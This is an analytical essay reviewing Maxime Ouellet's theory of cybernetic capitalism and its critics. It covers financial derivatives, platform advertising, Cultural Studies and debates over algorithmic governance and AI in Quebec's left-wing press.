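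In *Édifier un monde commun*, an essay on Quebec's 2012 student strike, Ouellet (2013) quotes Guy Breton, the rector of the Université de Montréal, as saying that brains must match the needs of business. He compares this with a remark by Patrick Le Lay, the head of the French channel TF1, that the channel sold Coca-Cola "available human brain time". Ouellet connects both remarks with teaching by "competences". He cites a teacher, Marcel Goulet, who noticed literature students trying harder to show that they could spot a writer's device than to respond to the work.

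The two quotations show how executives talked, and Goulet's observation comes from classrooms, but they don't show how common the change is. Universities have also never ignored employers. Ouellet himself says that the Parent report of the 1960s, on which Quebec built its modern school system, was meant both to pass on a common culture and to supply industry with producers and consumers. Ouellet and Martin say that American universities of the same period trained technocrats, and that the Rockefeller, Carnegie and Ford foundations steered social science away from politics. They claim only that those universities had "relative autonomy", which is hard to measure.

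### From gold to options

Ouellet traces the financial markets that price these assets to 1971. Under the Bretton Woods system of 1944, governments fixed their currencies against the dollar, and foreign central banks could exchange dollars for gold at $35 an ounce. Nixon ended that exchange in 1971, and by 1973 the main currencies were floating. In the essay on Baudrillard, Ouellet argues that, as a result, computerised markets replaced the institutions through which states had controlled their money.

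States did lose control of exchange rates, but fixed rates had also constrained them, because a government had to defend its currency whenever investors sold it. Canada chose to let its dollar float in 1970, a year before Nixon acted, and central banks still set interest rates. Ouellet has better evidence about communications. In 1973 banks founded SWIFT, a network for payment messages, and Reuters launched Monitor, which gave dealers currency prices in real time. Dealers needed such services once rates could change by the minute. Ouellet reported in 2009 that a Citibank vice-president then argued that governments could not restrict flows of capital without restricting flows of information. Others began to describe investors who withdrew money from a country as "voting" on its budget.

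Also in 1973, the Chicago Board Options Exchange opened, and Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for pricing options. An option is a derivative, a contract whose value depends on the price of something else. It can give its owner the right to buy a share later at a price fixed now. Suppose a share costs $100 and will be worth either $120 or $80 next month, and an investor can borrow without interest. An option to buy the share next month for $100 will then be worth either $20 or nothing. The investor can get the same result by combining $10 of his own money with a $40 loan to buy half a share. The half share will be worth $60 or $40, which leaves $20 or nothing after he repays the loan. The option should therefore cost $10 too. Black and Scholes extended this reasoning to prices that move continuously.

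Ouellet says that in such markets value no longer corresponds to anything fundamental. The example partly supports this, because the calculation takes the $100 as given, whether or not the company is worth it. But the option is still tied to a share in a company. Ouellet also writes that the formula created these derivatives and that the calculations required powerful computers, but Chicago traders had dealt in grain futures since the nineteenth century, the options exchange opened shortly before the formula appeared in print, and early users carried its results on sheets of paper. The work of the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, whom Ouellet cites, supports a more careful version of the claim. MacKenzie found that option prices moved closer to the formula as traders used it, and away from it after the crash of 1987.

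Ouellet links these markets to cybernetics through efficient-market theory, which the economist Eugene Fama set out in 1970. According to Fama, share prices already reflect what investors know about companies' prospects, so nobody can reliably beat the market using that information. The theory does resemble Hayek's account of prices, and Ouellet is probably right that it made speculation look scientific. However, his only explicit case of cybernetics in finance is an investment model that Jerry Felsen published in 1975, and Felsen's title set the cybernetic approach against efficient-market theory. The word "cybernetic" explains little if it covers both the theory and a model presented as its rival.

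Michael Jensen, whom Ouellet calls a disciple of Fama, applied the theory to companies by treating the firm as a set of contracts. Managers became the shareholders' agents, and share options were supposed to make them act in the shareholders' interest. Martin and Ouellet argue that companies which had once negotiated between managers, employees and the state now put the share price first. They note that Canada's hundred best-paid executives received an average of $7.3 million in 2008, or 174 times the average wage. They add that most research contradicts the claim that such pay disciplines managers, and point to the scandals at Enron and WorldCom. This is the strongest part of the financial case, because one can trace how an economist's theory shaped the terms of managers' contracts.

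The extent of automated trading is harder to measure. In 2015 Ouellet wrote that algorithms carried out an estimated 40 per cent of financial transactions, without saying whose estimate it was. Estimates depend heavily on the definition. In 2014 the European Securities and Markets Authority studied high-frequency trading, the fastest kind, in European shares. It found 24 per cent of the value traded when it counted firms that specialised in the practice, and 43 per cent when it went by how quickly traders changed or cancelled their orders. Common estimates for American shares in recent years are around half. These figures leave out bonds and currencies, so they cannot confirm a claim about financial transactions in general. An algorithm may also only be splitting up a large order that a pension fund's manager decided to place.

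### The derivative and the user profile

Ouellet sees the same logic in online advertising. Drawing on the sociologist Adam Arvidsson, he says that a derivative combines fragments of many risks into an asset that corresponds to nothing material, and that a user profile likewise combines the behaviour of many other users into a virtual identity that is not the person's own. He adds, following Zuboff, that the platforms' automated auctions put a price on what users will do next, much as a futures market fixes a price for an asset at a later date.

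The comparison works better for securities made from pooled loans than for options, which usually concern a single asset. A bank pools a thousand mortgages, estimates how many borrowers will default, and sells investors a share of the payments. A platform records that a woman has watched hiking videos, and that two in every hundred people who watched them clicked on an advertisement for boots. If a click is worth $1 to the bootmaker, showing her the advertisement is worth about two cents, and the bootmaker bids accordingly. In both cases, a particular person is represented by a probability that buyers can compare with others, without anyone needing to know why the borrower might default or why the hiker might want boots.

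The investor, however, owns a legal claim to later payments and can resell it, while the bootmaker gets only one showing of an advertisement and the platform keeps the profile. The bank and the platform also pool people for opposite purposes. The bank adds mortgages so that no single borrower matters much, whereas the platform adds users so that it can infer more about each one. Both have a material basis. Houses secured the mortgages, and many Americans lost theirs after 2007, while the platform soon finds out whether the woman clicked. Insurance is a closer parallel, since an insurer sets one customer's premium by what has happened to others like her. Life insurers already charged by age in the eighteenth century, so judging a person by other people's records is not peculiar to cybernetic capitalism.

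Companies now record more data than before and can act on it faster. Chris Anderson, then the editor of *Wired*, wrote in 2008 that with enough data "the numbers speak for themselves", and that theories of human behaviour were no longer needed. Ouellet rightly objects that facts mean nothing until somebody interprets them. In their chapter for George and Hübner, he and his co-authors give examples of what companies hope to do with the data. Amazon patented a way to start delivering a product before the customer has paid for it. Airlines could vary the price of a ticket with the buyer's age, income or ethnic origin. IBM told marketers that customers no longer wanted to belong to a "segment". Google's Eric Schmidt thought that most people wanted Google to tell them what to do next.

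Ouellet claims that platforms regulate conduct. Patents are weak evidence of this because they prove only that a company had an idea, and the claims of Schmidt and IBM are weak because both had products to sell. Revenue is firmer evidence. Meta, which owns Facebook, took in $164.5 billion in 2024, nearly all of it from advertising, so advertisers clearly value what it offers. But they may be overpaying. When economists working with eBay switched off its paid search advertising in some regions, sales hardly fell, because most of the buyers would have come anyway. Only experiments like this can show how far platforms regulate conduct.

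### Castells, Hardt and Negri, and cognitive capitalism

In 2009 Ouellet accused most writers on the global economy of "technological fetishism", the belief that technology replaces social relations. He traced this belief to the idea of an informational or immaterial economy, citing the sociologist Manuel Castells and the philosophers Michael Hardt and Antonio Negri. In his view, they mistake banks' and computer companies' stories about themselves for a description of the world.

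Castells argued in *The Rise of the Network Society* (1996) that firms and governments had reorganised as networks, which can add or drop members as needed, and that productivity now depended on using knowledge to produce more knowledge. He could reply to critics that he called the result capitalism and supported his account with employment statistics from several countries. A reader can accept his findings about how firms are organised without accepting the claims those firms make in their advertising.

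Hardt and Negri are more vulnerable to Ouellet's criticism. In *Empire* (2000), they described "immaterial labour", which produces services, knowledge or feelings, as when a nurse reassures a patient. Such work requires people to cooperate on their own initiative, and Hardt and Negri hoped that workers would learn from it to run society without capital. Ouellet's account of expert systems answers them well. These programs broke down what accountants and lawyers knew into rules for a computer, much as Frederick Taylor's scientific management had broken down manual work into separate movements. Yet Ouellet also says that the programs ran into trouble because specialists had to write and change every rule by hand. Hardt and Negri could take this as a sign that managers had not captured everything the workers knew.

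The charge fits the theory of cognitive capitalism less well. In *Compte-rendu du livre de Yann Moulier-Boutang Le capitalisme cognitif*, Bourdages-Sylvain (2011) explains that Moulier-Boutang sees a third form of capitalism, after the mercantile and the industrial, whose main source of value is people's collective inventiveness. Firms profit by capturing benefits that arise outside the market, such as knowledge that spreads from one person to another. But Moulier-Boutang rejected theories of the information society because they underrated the power of capital, and he thought workers were becoming more subordinate. A more damaging objection, which Bourdages-Sylvain reports from François Fourquet, is that a worker on an assembly line and an engineer writing Linux both draw on collective intelligence. If so, capitalism did not start to depend on knowledge in the 1970s.

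Fourquet's objection also applies to Ouellet, who has often used his rivals' descriptions. In 2010 Ouellet and Martin wrote that physical labour was no longer the main source of productivity in the knowledge economy, and in 2013 Ouellet called that economy a "cognitive neo-capitalism". In 2009 he criticised writers who described finance as a virtual system cut off from the real economy, but in 2021 he wrote that value in automated finance had become a sign without any material anchor, and that information had replaced gold as the measure of value. Wriston, then head of Citicorp, had said much the same in 1984, when he announced that an "information standard" had replaced the gold standard.

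## How Quebec and francophone critics read the book

Published discussion of the book is sparse and comes from a small circle. The only easily found review is by Martin Blais, then an associate professor of social communication at Université Saint-Paul in Ottawa. Philippe de Grosbois, a Montreal sociology teacher who criticised a passage of the book in 2024, has also published with Écosociété, the book's publisher. So have Jonathan Durand Folco and Jonathan Martineau, whose theory of digital capitalism Ouellet attacked that year. Durand Folco teaches at Université Saint-Paul. Readers can use these critics' arguments to assess the book, but not to infer what economists or sociologists elsewhere think of it.

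### Blais's review

Blais found the book extremely abstract and ambitious, and he thought it succeeded, although Ouellet had developed some parts more than others. He compared its analytical force to that of Nicos Poulantzas's books of the 1970s. Poulantzas was a Greek-French Marxist who argued that the state serves capital because of its place in capitalist society, regardless of who runs it. Blais meant the comparison as praise, but in a well-known 1970 criticism, the political scientist Ralph Miliband had accused Poulantzas of "structural super-determinism" because his theory seemed to leave officials nothing to decide.

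Blais objects to Ouellet on similar grounds. He calls the book a magnificent example of a "theory of domination" that remains holist, despite its insistent reminders to think dialectically. Holist theories explain what people and institutions do by the system they belong to, and Blais thinks the system in Ouellet's account ends up determining everything.

Blais also doubts that Ouellet's method can establish the book's claims. He reads Ouellet as assuming that reflection and argument can give scientific knowledge of society if the thinker sees past fetishism, grasps the system as a whole and finds the main mechanisms in its basic institutions. Blais answers that a writer who only reflects and compares other people's texts can produce a coherent account but cannot show that it is true. Hayek's account of the market is also coherent, and it contradicts Ouellet's.

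Blais had read the book once and did not claim to have understood all of it. He rejected its theory of society and, even more firmly, its theory of knowledge, which makes his praise more credible than a sympathiser's would be. He finished the book convinced that he should read the recent Marxist work on value.

### Ouellet's answers

Ouellet's other writings contain answers to some of these objections. In his 2009 article, he wrote that structures frame what people can do without wholly determining it. In his review of Durand Folco and Martineau's book, he explicitly criticises holism as one-sided because it leaves out how particular practices affect the whole in turn. His example is the Marxism of Louis Althusser, which strongly influenced Poulantzas.

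Ouellet therefore rejects the position that Blais attributes to him, but his analysis does not always follow his stated method. In *L'intelligence artificielle* (2024), a special issue of the Quebec left-wing journal *Nouveaux Cahiers du socialisme*, De Grosbois quotes a passage from the 2016 book. Ouellet writes there that algorithms and big data annihilate people's capacity to institute norms through their common practice, because they regulate society by anticipating what people will do. Blais's charge fits this passage, since people without that capacity can no longer act back on society as a whole.

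Ouellet has a good answer to the criticism about loose use of words in the case of "dialectic". *La dialectique ou l'organisation* explains the term through a dispute between philosophers. Empiricists such as David Hume argued that people see one billiard ball strike another and the second one move, but never see a law that makes it move. Immanuel Kant replied that the mind supplies the idea of causality, without which experience would be a jumble. Ouellet thinks this rescued reason but left a gap between subject and object, and between how things are and how they ought to be. G. W. F. Hegel held that such oppositions express real conflicts in history, so people have to overcome them in practice as well as in thought. Marx then located the conflict in work under capitalism. On this account, a dialectical critic looks in an existing society for the possibilities it contains and blocks.

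Ouellet's use of "fetishism" is harder to defend. In the essay on Baudrillard, he extends the term from commodities to the clock and the computer. In *Nouveaux Cahiers du socialisme*, he calls modern technology a fetish because it hides the human and natural energy it consumes. Yet he denies that commodity fetishism is an illusion, while the fetishism he attributes to technology is one, since learning how much electricity a data centre uses is enough to dispel it.

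Ouellet has no direct answer to Blais's demand that a theory be more than coherent, but he later concedes the point in practice. In 2024, he argues that finance still drives the big digital companies and cites empirical studies that contradict his opponents' theory, which implies that such studies could also refute his own.

### Cultural Studies and the "Fake Left"

Blais admitted that he felt jubilant reading Ouellet's attacks on other left-wing thinkers, including Hardt and Negri and Cultural Studies scholars. He agreed that a left which refuses to theorise conflict becomes politically inept, but he saw no need to call all of these thinkers unwitting neoliberals.

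Ouellet (2022) makes the longest case against Cultural Studies in *De la New Left à la Fake Left*, but he admires the field's founders, Raymond Williams and E. P. Thompson. Williams defined culture as a whole way of life, including institutions as well as art. Working-class culture therefore included trade unions, cooperatives and political parties, even though the class had produced few great novels. Thompson described a popular culture that was "rebellious in defence of custom", as when eighteenth-century crowds forced dealers to sell grain at the traditional price. Both men found norms that capital had not created, and Ouellet needs such norms to explain how societies could limit capital.

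In Ouellet's account, cultural studies went wrong with Stuart Hall, the Jamaican-born sociologist who made the field famous. Influenced by Althusser and Michel Foucault, Hall reduced culture to ideology. He and his colleagues looked for resistance in the styles of youth subcultures, and they described neoliberalism as an authoritarian populist "discourse", missing its impersonal, cybernetic side. American academics then combined the field with French theory and made it the main theory of identity politics. By celebrating people's ability to resist, they unintentionally helped to justify the deregulation of the media and finance. Ouellet calls the result the "Fake Left". He argues that the New Left of the 1960s had offered a different view of a shared reality, whereas the Fake Left treats reality as the arbitrary product of discourse.

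Hall could reply that he had theorised conflict. In January 1979, months before Margaret Thatcher became prime minister, he argued that she was winning over working-class voters because she spoke to their real frustrations with the state. In 1984, Bob Jessop and three co-authors made much the same objection as Ouellet, that Hall paid too little attention to economics and institutions. Hall answered that he had never offered a complete explanation of Thatcherism, and the gaps in his theory do not make it neoliberal.

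The accusation better fits some later writers, such as John Fiske, who celebrated the meanings viewers make for themselves from television programmes. Even so, Ouellet would have to show that somebody used these ideas to deregulate. Mark Fowler, who relaxed American broadcasting rules in the 1980s, called television a "toaster with pictures". He relied on ordinary free-market arguments and did not need Cultural Studies.

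The field also has a method that could test Ouellet's reading of the Quebec bank advertisements. David Morley, one of Hall's colleagues, showed a BBC current affairs programme to 29 groups and published the results in 1980. Bank managers and trade unionists understood the programme quite differently.

### From the book to artificial intelligence

After 2016, Ouellet applied the book's framework to new subjects, including the environment and, most importantly, artificial intelligence. *Capitalisme cybernétique et gouvernance algorithmique à l'ère de l'Anthropocène* (Ouellet, 2020) argues that automated systems, presented as a way to manage ecological problems in real time, give capital a new source of profit. In *La dialectique ou l'organisation*, which deals with artificial intelligence, he adds to the cybernetic and neoliberal revolutions a third, in which salaried managers took over large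 companies from their owners. Ouellet argues that, as a result of all three, sovereignty passed from the state to the organisation and computer code began to replace law. His main case is Montreal's AI industry.

He uses "algorithmic governance" to mean rule by automated decisions that anticipate events. He says those who govern this way no longer need to know the causes of a social problem, because they act on its effects. A school board could use a model to identify the pupils most likely to drop out and send each one a tutor, without anyone asking why so many leave certain schools. This is tempting because tutors are cheaper than reform. But the same figures would also show parents which schools lose the most pupils, and parents could still demand an explanation.

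In the 2024 essay in *Nouveaux Cahiers du socialisme*, Ouellet adds two links between Hayek and AI. The first is Frank Rosenblatt, the psychologist who built an early neural network in the 1950s. Ouellet says Hayek was one of Rosenblatt's main inspirations, and concludes that today's learning algorithms contain a neoliberal idea of the individual and society. Rosenblatt did acknowledge Hayek, along with the psychologist Donald Hebb, but he drew on Hayek's theory of the brain in *The Sensory Order*, not on his theory of markets. A modern neural network also learns differently from the way Hayek's market adjusts. Engineers choose a single measure of error, and the training procedure changes every connection in the network to reduce it. This looks more like planning than like Hayek's market, in which traders each pursue their own aims.

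The second link is Herbert Simon, a pioneer of the older kind of AI that follows explicit rules. Ouellet says that Simon wanted to build into machines the idealised rationality of the entrepreneur in standard economics, but also that Simon took from Hayek the idea that people's rationality is limited. These claims are hard to reconcile, because Simon developed the idea of limited rationality to challenge the idealised one. Ouellet is more convincing when he connects Simon with management. Simon studied how organisations divide decisions into smaller steps, and Ouellet reasonably compares this with Taylor's division of manual work. He also notes that Simon, unlike Hayek, thought large organisations could plan with the help of AI, which makes it harder to present Simon as a forerunner of a neoliberal technology.

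Ouellet also argues that investors produced the excitement about generative AI to sustain the hope of future revenue. Events since then have supported only part of this claim. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026) that OpenAI had almost tripled its quarterly revenue in a year but had made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. Customers are clearly paying for the technology, but investors are still waiting for profits.

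### A critic who thought AI was mediocre

De Grosbois accuses Ouellet and his frequent co-author Éric Martin of exaggerating what AI can do. He thinks that critics who describe the technology as all-powerful repeat the industry's own advertising and distract readers from present harms, such as fake nude images of women made without their consent. In his view, these critics also overlook the people AI hurts most, because they present it as a threat to humanity in general, and their claim that an entirely new era has begun keeps them from seeing that old forms of domination continue in a new form.

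His own evidence was about errors. In figures published in 2018, only 2 of 104 alerts from the London police's facial recognition system were correct. The American Civil Liberties Union had counted six wrongful arrests based on such systems, and all six people were Black. He also cited a journalist who thought driverless cars would not succeed. That example is weaker now, since Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) that the company's driverless cars were giving more than half a million rides a week.

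More capable AI weakens de Grosbois's first objection but not his argument about unequal harm. He quotes the Algorithmic Justice League, an American campaign group, which warns that correcting a system's errors may only make it more useful for mass surveillance. A facial recognition system that never misidentified anyone would still let the police monitor a particular group more closely. Ouellet writes about people in general losing the capacity to institute norms, and that description cannot show how harm differs between groups.

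### The dispute over *Le capital algorithmique*

Durand Folco and Martineau's *Le capital algorithmique* ("Algorithmic Capital", 2023) sets out twenty theses in 492 pages. An English summary on the Marxist Sociology Blog, *Understanding a new age of algorithmic capital* (2024), describes the book as the result of a multidisciplinary project on technology and capitalism over the past two decades. Its central claim is that algorithms have changed the basic process by which capital accumulates, a change as important as the industrial revolution. The book lists "cybernetic capitalism" among thirteen existing labels for the new economy. Durand Folco and Martineau see the number of labels as a sign that capitalism really has changed, but say that so many labels risk adding to the confusion, and they propose "algorithmic capital" instead.

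Ouellet replied in the journal *Philosophiques* that they had mistaken an old development for a new one. Drawing on the economist Thorstein Veblen, he dates the change to the rise of the large corporation in the early twentieth century. Such corporations no longer compete mainly on price. They make money from patents, brands, mergers and arrangements with governments, which give them a claim on future income. Advertisers were already collecting information about consumers after the Second World War, and today's platforms inherited their techniques. He also cites the economist Matthieu Montalban and two colleagues, who concluded that platforms accelerate the existing financial regime and do not replace it.

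This is good evidence against a clean break, but Durand Folco and Martineau do not quite claim one. In the sentence Ouellet quotes, they write that the new regime builds on financial neoliberalism, rearranges it and goes beyond it. Some of Ouellet's history is also doubtful. Following two American Marxists, he argues that ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, came from the need to absorb the surplus of large corporations through military spending. But the Pentagon official who launched the network in 1966 started with about $1 million, too little to absorb much surplus in an economy of some $800 billion. The explanation may work for the military budget as a whole, but it cannot explain why the Pentagon built this network.

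The sharpest disagreement is over whether people work when they post on Facebook. Durand Folco and Martineau say that users do work, and that their activity produces economic value, but Ouellet disagrees. He argues that in Marx's theory, a product's value depends on the labour needed to reproduce it, and copying data takes almost none. Suppose a bootmaker has $30 left from a pair of boots after paying for wages and materials, and gives $10 of it to a platform for advertising. In Ouellet's view, the bootmaker's workers produced that $10 and the platform only captured it, whereas Durand Folco and Martineau think the users whose data guided the advertisement helped produce it.

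The platform's accounts would look the same whether its users are workers or its income is rent, so they cannot settle the question. The answer matters more for politics. If users are workers, they might organise and demand payment. If the income is rent, a government could target its source by opening the platform's data to competitors or breaking up the company. Ouellet still rejects the economist Cédric Durand's view that such rents amount to a new feudalism, and Durand Folco and Martineau reject it too.

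His last objection is philosophical. They write that the problem is not AI itself but the capitalist relations around it, which determine much of how it develops. Ouellet takes this to mean that technology is neutral, and answers that AI is a specifically capitalist technology whose design already contains the aims of capital. He also criticises their attempt to build an ethics on the virtues of activists. He says they should have looked for norms that people in each society already hold and could use to create institutions to protect themselves. This resembles what he admires in Thompson, though he does not say which norms of present-day Quebec he has in mind.

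No published reply to this review is known, but *Nouveaux Cahiers du socialisme* printed essays by both sides in the same issue, and their practical positions there look closer than the tone of the quarrel suggests. Durand Folco imagines a society that has given up growth and uses a modest amount of AI under democratic control. Ouellet concludes that a society beyond capitalism will also have to be beyond the digital, or humanity will sink into "technological barbarism". He argues that the drive to produce more fixes the purposes of AI in advance. This is hard to reconcile with the kidney exchanges, whose algorithms work within limits that legislators set.
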